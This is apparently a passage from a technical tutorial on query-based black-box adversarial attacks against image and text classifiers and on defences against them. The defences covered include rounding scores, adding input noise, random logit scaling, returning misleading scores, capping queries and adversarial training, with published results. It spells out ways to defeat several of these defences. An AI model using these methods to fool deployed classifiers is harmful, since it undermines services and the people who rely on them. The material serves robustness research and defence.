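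In text, the attacker substitutes a word instead of taking a probe step. Suppose a classifier gives the review "a good film with a slow ending" a score of 0.80 for "positive". Replacing "good" with "decent" lowers the score to 0.62, while replacing "film" with "movie" lowers it to 0.79. The attacker compares the two drops directly, without dividing by a step size, and keeps "decent", so the change it tested becomes part of the attack, as in SimBA.

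For a text of 20 words with ten acceptable substitutes each, one round of trials takes 200 queries. Testing every combination would take more than 10²⁰. The attacker can save queries by first deleting each word in turn, which takes 20 queries and shows which words affect the score most. Testing ten substitutes for each of the top five words takes another 50. This can miss good substitutions, because deleting a word may change the score a lot even if none of its substitutes lowers it. Substitutions also interact, so the attacker has to test the remaining ones again after each change.

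The perturbation budget also changes. The attacker can limit how many words change, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the list of acceptable substitutes matters more than the number of changes.

The same approach works on images if the attacker treats each pixel as a choice between two values. Javeri and colleagues' BruSLeAttack does this by replacing a small number of pixels with those of a fixed artificial image. It uses the results of earlier replacements to decide which pixels to try next.

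An attacker who sees only labels can't rank the words, because a single substitution usually leaves the label unchanged. As in the boundary attacks, they can instead begin with a misclassified input. They replace many words at random until the label is wrong, then restore the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. If the first misclassified text has eight altered words, one pass takes eight queries. The distance to the original is a whole number of words, so the attacker can't measure a slope by changing direction slightly. They can only try restoring the words in a different order or start again with different substitutes.

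## Which defences interfere with the trials?

Every attack described so far compares a model's outputs on similar inputs. The model's owner can make these comparisons less informative by rounding the scores, adding noise or returning false scores, or can limit how many comparisons an attacker makes. Defences that only stop backpropagation from producing a useful gradient have little effect on an attacker who doesn't use backpropagation.

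### Hiding the gradient

Suppose the owner of the earlier three-input model rounds each input to one decimal place before computing the score. The score now changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation returns zero for all three inputs. But the model still has adversarial examples. For example, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1, raising b from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowering c from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces p to 0.45 and changes the class.

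Rounding inputs to one decimal place is a form of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. Central differences with h = 0.1 still find the same slopes as they would without rounding, because the raised and lowered values already have one decimal place. With h = 0.01, the estimated slopes would all be zero, because rounding would undo every change to the input. The attacker only needs a step large enough to change the rounded value.

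Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, retested four published defences that had seemed to work. The budgets are in brightness levels out of 255:

| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
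| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% | Projected gradient descent |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | 1% | Gradient steps over random settings |

JPEG compression discards fine detail by rounding, so it has no useful gradient. In the earlier test, the attacker made adversarial examples for the undefended model, and the defence then compressed them. Uesato and colleagues instead treated the compression and the classifier as a single function and ran SPSA on it.

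PixelDefend adjusts each image to look more like the training images before classifying it. The adjustment takes many steps, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through them. SPSA avoids this problem because it needs only the final scores. The attack was so slow that it was tested on only 100 images, and the test used a reimplementation of the defence, so the 10% figure is approximate.

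The attackers broke the other two defences without any trials. The denoising network has an ordinary gradient, but its original evaluation relied on examples made for the undefended model. For random resizing, the attackers drew a new random setting at each step and followed the gradient for that setting. Finite differences are therefore only one way to expose a weak evaluation, though they are the most useful one when backpropagation fails.

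### Using trials to test a defence

A black-box attack with too few queries can also make a model look safe. In the same study, Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 2 levels and up to 300 steps. They varied the number of finite-difference estimates per step:

| Estimates per step | Accuracy left by SPSA | Accuracy left by NES | Accuracy left by ZOO |
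|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With 256 estimates per step, someone could conclude that this model resists attack on nearly a third of images, although it has no defence. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 per step in their main experiments, for up to 100 steps. An image that takes all 100 steps therefore needs more than 800,000 evaluations. A researcher can run that many on their own computer, but an attacker paying for queries probably can't afford them.

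*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that anyone proposing a defence try at least one attack that doesn't use the model's gradients and one that uses only its labels. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker does, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. If an attack using finite differences succeeds more often, the model's gradient is probably misleading. The paper advises comparing the attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the black-box attack works.

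Uesato and colleagues applied this test to a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% under projected gradient descent and 51% under SPSA. For just 0.2% of the images, SPSA succeeded where projected gradient descent had failed, so they found little sign of masking.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the measured accuracy is right, because SPSA and projected gradient descent can get stuck in the same places. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained a more robust CIFAR-10 network partly on unlabelled photographs. SPSA left it with 64.9% accuracy and projected gradient descent with 61.1%, so projected gradient descent was the stronger attack, as expected. A third attack, which aimed at every wrong class in turn and kept the best result, reduced accuracy to 56.3%. On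 some of the images that only this attack could fool, the outcome of projected gradient descent depended on its random starting point, which suggested some masking.

Evaluations of white-box defences now use score-based attacks to check for gradient masking. AutoAttack, the standard collection, includes Square Attack alongside its gradient-based attacks. Evaluations of defences for services that return scores use score-based attacks because those are the attacks the services face. Dashtbani and colleagues tested their 2026 defence against six of them, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

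Cutting small scores to zero interferes directly with the trials, as does randomness in the model. Carlini and colleagues noted that either can make score-based attacks fail.

### Rounding the scores

A service can round its scores before returning them. Bhagoji and colleagues rounded to two decimal places, which limited their finite-difference attacks to a success rate of at most 28.0%. But they didn't change the attack settings, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker could do with a larger probe step.

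The three-input model shows why the step matters. Its score at the starting point is 0.7685, and the service now reports 0.77.

| Value tested | Rounded scores, h = 0.01 | Slope | Rounded scores, h = 0.1 | Slope | Exact slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.77 and 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.356 |
| b | 0.77 and 0.77 | 0 | 0.75 and 0.79 | −0.2 | −0.178 |
| c | 0.77 and 0.77 | 0 | 0.78 and 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.089 |

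With h = 0.01, two of the three estimated slopes are zero. With h = 0.1, all three have the right sign and are within about 13% of the exact values, so a sign step produces the same altered input as it would with unrounded scores.

The best probe step grows with the cube root of the error in the scores. If the third derivative stays the same, rounding the scores to two decimals therefore makes the best step only about 44 times as large as with 32-bit scores.

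Rounding the scores is more effective on large images, because even changing one pixel among 268,203 from black to white may not change a score by 0.01. An attacker can produce larger differences in the score by changing many pixels in the same trial, as random groups and Square Attack do.

Rounding is also more effective on confident models. When the small model's sum is multiplied by 10, the starting score is 0.999994 and all six probes with h = 0.1 return 1.00. With h = 0.35, lowering a gives 0.99, while the trials on b and c still show no change. But once the attacker has lowered a by 0.35, the score is on a steeper part of the curve, where rounding no longer hides the signs for b and c from probes of the same size.

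The owner can round further, until only the winning label is left, but the attacker can still use the slower label-only methods. Honest users also lose information, such as whether a classifier's confidence is 0.51 or 0.99, which a doctor or a fraud analyst may want to know.

### How many repeats does noise require?

Noise differs from rounding because an attacker can average it out. Suppose the service adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 to each score. A central difference subtracts two scores with independent noise, so the difference has noise of 0.01 × √2, or 0.0141. Dividing by 2h turns this into an error in the slope:

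slope error = σ / (√2 · h)

With h = 0.01, the error is 0.71, twice the largest slope in the three-input model. Repeating the trial n times and averaging divides the error by √n. The number of repeats that brings the error down to the size of a slope g is therefore

n = σ² / (2h²g²)

| Value tested | Slope | Repeats with h = 0.01 | Repeats with h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.356 | 4 | 1 |
| b | −0.178 | 16 | 1 |
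| c | 0.089 | 63 | 1 |

With the smaller step, a round takes 83 trials, or 166 queries, instead of six. Even then, if the noise follows a bell curve, each sign has a 16% chance of being wrong. Halving the error again would take four times as many queries. With h = 0.1, the error is 0.071, and a single trial on c gives the right sign about 90% of the time. Making the probe step ten times as large reduces the error as much as repeating each trial 100 times, provided the curve stays fairly straight over that distance.

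The service also has to draw new noise for every query. If it adds the same secret number to a score each time, the number cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another. Carlini and colleagues use a similar example, a fixed random vector added to a network's outputs, to show what a defender can't expect to keep secret.

An attacker who uses random directions shouldn't repeat each trial. Suppose they have N trials in total and spend M on each direction. The SPSA estimate of one slope then has an average squared error of

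(M·S + σ²/2h²) / N

where S is the sum of the squares of all the other slopes. The noise term is the same for any M, but the other term grows with M because the attacker tries fewer directions. Trying a new direction averages out both kinds of error, while repeating an old one averages out only the noise.

In random search, by contrast, the attacker keeps or rejects each change based on one comparison, so a noisy output can lead to a wrong decision. Repeating the query makes that less likely.

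### Random Noise Defense

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the input instead of the score. For every query, the service shifts each pixel by a random amount with standard deviation ν and classifies the result.

How well the defence works depends on the ratio of ν, the size of the defender's random shift, to h, the attacker's probe step. Let G be the length of the gradient. If the loss is nearly linear, a random probe of size h changes it by about h·G. The defender also randomly shifts each of the two queries, which changes the difference in the loss by about √2·ν·G. The noise is therefore about √2·ν/h times as large as the change the attacker wants to measure. G cancels, so a steeper or flatter model doesn't help the attacker.

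When ν and h were both 0.01, NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images. But larger probes give less accurate gradients. On ImageNet, increasing h from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%, and that of the bandit attack from 5.0% to 25.7%.

Qin and colleagues also tested an attacker who repeats every query and averages the answers. They set ν to 0.02, about five brightness levels, and limited each attack to 10,000 queries in total. The table gives the share of images on which the attack failed:

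| Attack and images | No repeats | 5 queries per answer | 10 queries per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| NES, ImageNet | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |

Averaging cut Square Attack's failures by more than half but made little difference to NES, much as the calculation above suggests. NES also had a poor probe step in this test, at 0.001, a twentieth of the defender's noise.

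In their final comparison, they let the attacker choose both the probe step and the number of repeats:

| Version of the model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Square Attack succeeds | ImageNet accuracy | Square Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.6% | 98.0% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 88.4% | 73.0% | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuned on noisy images, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 62.2% | 71.2% | 85.4% |

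Against plain input noise, NES failed on 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 24.5% of ImageNet photographs. The bandit attack failed on about half of the images in each set. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images let the defender add more noise with little further loss of accuracy. Even so, Square Attack fooled the ImageNet network on 85% of photographs.

Honest users pay for the noise in accuracy, and they may get different labels for the same photograph if they submit it twice.

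Qin and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the attacker's error that grow with ν/h. They conclude that averaging has a limited effect because one term in the bounds remains however often the attacker repeats a query. But a larger upper bound only weakens the guarantee that an attack will work, and doesn't prove that it will fail. The experiments are better evidence, and they show that the defence's benefit depends heavily on which attack the service faces.

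### Random logit scaling

Noise can change the winning label. Dashtbani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive number, m, which leaves the classes in the same order. The service draws a new m for every query.

In the earlier cat example, the scores were 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", which gives a margin of 0.45. With m = 2, the scores become 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, and the margin is 0.77. With m = 0.5, they become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, and the margin is 0.22. The margin can therefore more than triple between two queries of the same photograph, a much larger change than a small change to a pixel would cause.

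With m between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 43.1% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 100% to 48.5% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. NES's success rate on the ResNet-50 fell from 99.3% to 56.9%, and the bandit attack's on the ResNet-18 fell to 1.6%.

To test an adapted attack, Dashtbani and colleagues averaged repeated answers in Square Attack. They allowed 1,000 steps, so more repeats meant more queries in total:

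| Defence | Success, no repeats | 5 queries per answer | 10 queries per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |

Logit scaling withstood averaging better than input noise did. When the attacker did not repeat queries, successful attacks against the wider range of m took only about 10 queries on average. The first stripes and squares would probably have fooled the model on most of these images whatever scores it returned, and a defence that changes only the scores cannot prevent that.

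There may be a better way to attack this defence than averaging. Scaling multiplies every difference between two log-scores by the same m, so an attacker can cancel m by dividing one difference by another. In the cat example, the gap between "cat" and "dog" is 0.39 times the gap between "cat" and "fox", whether m is 0.5, 1 or 2. This ratio reaches zero when "dog" and "cat" have equal scores, so it could serve as an attack loss, and it takes one query per image instead of ten.

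The method needs at least three classes and enough digits in the small scores. With m near 1,000, most losing scores would be too small to store and would come back as zero. But the threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues avoids this problem because the service returns the scaled logits themselves. The ratio is also an imperfect substitute for the margin, since it falls if "fox" becomes less likely. Dividing by the spread of all the logits would reduce that problem.

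Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence scores become less reliable. Dashtbani and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This error rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with m up to 10, and to 4.5% with m up to 1,000. They advise against using the defence without further calibration where people rely on confidence scores, as in some medical applications.

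### Giving consistent but misleading answers

Averaging repeated queries doesn't help against a defence that uses no randomness. One such defence, AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers", 2022), adjusts the logits so that the loss the attacker measures goes up in places where the true loss goes down. In one version, the measured loss rises and falls in a wave as the true loss falls, so an attacker who only accepts steps that lower the measured loss gets stuck in the first trough.

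Dashtbani and colleagues got past this version of AAA with a small change to Square Attack. After a set number of failed steps in a row, the attacker starts accepting changes that make the loss worse, which moves the image past the next peak in the loss. When that stops working, the attacker switches back. This raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries in successful attacks rose from 115 to 2,946. Another version of AAA reverses the slope of the loss, so an attacker who knows about it can step the opposite way.

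Javeri and colleagues' gradient confusion defence is more flexible. For each query, the service computes the true gradient of the attack loss, then looks for a list of scores whose gradient points as far as possible in the opposite direction. The winning class has to stay the same, and the sum of the absolute changes to the scores can't exceed a limit ξ.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with three kinds of network and four attacks, and report better protection than earlier defences with no loss of accuracy. Their evaluation also includes adapted attacks. The service doesn't need to retrain its model, but it must compute gradients of the logits for each incoming image, which takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass. Users also receive altered confidence scores, though ξ limits how far these can differ from the true scores.

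That limit also restricts the defence. Changing one score changes the margin by at most the same amount, so the reported margin is always within ξ of the true margin. If an alteration lowers the true margin by more than 2ξ, the reported margin must fall too.

Suppose ξ is 0.1 in the three-input model. A trial on a with h = 0.1 gives true margins of 0.604 and 0.462, a gap of 0.142. This is less than 2ξ, so the service could reverse it. Lowering a by the full 0.35 reduces the true margin from 0.537 to 0.245, a fall of 0.292, which is more than 2ξ and so too large to hide. The defence should therefore work best against small probes and on confident models, where even sizeable changes to the input barely move the scores.

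Javeri and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a service that returns the true scores with probability p and misleading ones otherwise. As with input noise, the theorem gives an upper bound on the attacker's remaining gradient. This bound grows as p approaches zero, and they argue that p should therefore be as small as possible. At p = 0 the bound becomes infinite, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the attack.

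These defences rarely or never change the winning label, so an attacker can switch to a label-only attack. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that logit scaling offers little protection against such attacks.

### Limiting and comparing queries

A cap on queries makes every other defence more effective, because it limits how many repeated queries an attacker can average. When Qin and colleagues let the total query budget grow with the number of repeats, averaging ten queries for each answer reduced NES's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 48.4% to 34.2%. The average successful attack then took 5,763 queries instead of 1,448. A service that limited each user to 2,000 queries would have prevented many of those successes.

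How much a query cap achieves by itself depends on the attack. A cap of 2,000 queries allows one full round of central differences on an MNIST digit, but less than 0.5% of a round on an Inception-v3 photograph. Square Attack usually needs far fewer than 2,000 queries on an undefended network, so the cap would hardly affect it. A cap low enough to stop Square Attack would also block legitimate users, such as a shop sorting a few hundred product photographs.

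A service can instead look for queries that resemble one another. Qin and colleagues describe two earlier proposals that do this by comparing each new query with a stored history. This suits trial perturbation because an attacker's queries are nearly identical. If one copy of an image has a single pixel value raised by 0.1 and another copy has the same value lowered by 0.1, the two are an L2 distance of 0.2 apart. In an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, no two candidate images of 224 by 224 pixels can be more than 39 apart. Two unrelated photographs of that size whose values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart.

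The service only has to detect that one customer keeps sending versions of the same picture, not decide whether any single image is adversarial. Some honest customers also send similar images, such as video frames, bursts of photographs or repeated uploads of an edited image, so a strict threshold would block them. The service also has to store the queries, or a compact summary of each, and search them whenever a new one arrives. Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can leave long gaps between queries, which forces the service to keep a long and expensive history.

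### Training a model that is harder to fool

The defences above leave the adversarial examples in place and make them harder to find. Adversarial training tries to remove them. At each training step, the programmer alters the training images with a white-box attack, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The aim is to choose weights w that minimise

average over training images of [ max L(w, x + δ, y) ]

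where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The attack used in training only approximates that maximum.

In the three-input model, the sum starts at 1.2, and moving each input by ε in the worst direction lowers it by (2 + 1 + 0.5)·ε, or 3.5ε. The class therefore changes once ε exceeds 0.343, which is why the earlier attack with 0.35 just succeeded. The confident version, with its sum multiplied by 10, has the same limit.

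A model that left out b and used 2a + 0.5c would start with a score of 1.4, which an attacker could lower by at most 2.5ε. The attacker would need ε above 0.56 to succeed, so one limited to 0.35 would fail even with perfect gradients. But this model would make mistakes on ordinary inputs for which b matters. Adversarial training often involves a similar compromise between robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs.

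Adversarial training differs from gradient masking, as Bhagoji and colleagues' results on one adversarially trained MNIST model illustrate. The white-box attack succeeded on only 11.0% of images and the finite-difference attack on only 11.6%, so the estimated gradients were about as useful as the exact ones.

On harder images, adversarial training protects less and lowers accuracy more. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 89.5% accurate, compared with 96.6% for the ordinary one, and Square Attack still succeeded on 50.1% of images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 61.6%, and Square Attack succeeded on 84.1%. Training also takes longer. For the 2019 network that kept 56.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, every training step required ten attack steps, each with a forward and backward pass.

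Training can also cause masking by accident. If the programmer trains the network against a single-step attack from a fixed starting point, the network may learn to make that step useless while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it.

A service can combine adversarial training with the other defences. When Qin and colleagues added input noise to their adversarially trained networks, Square Attack's success rate fell from 50.1% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.1% to 61.4% on ImageNet. The networks' accuracy fell by a further 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet, although the researchers describe it as maintained.
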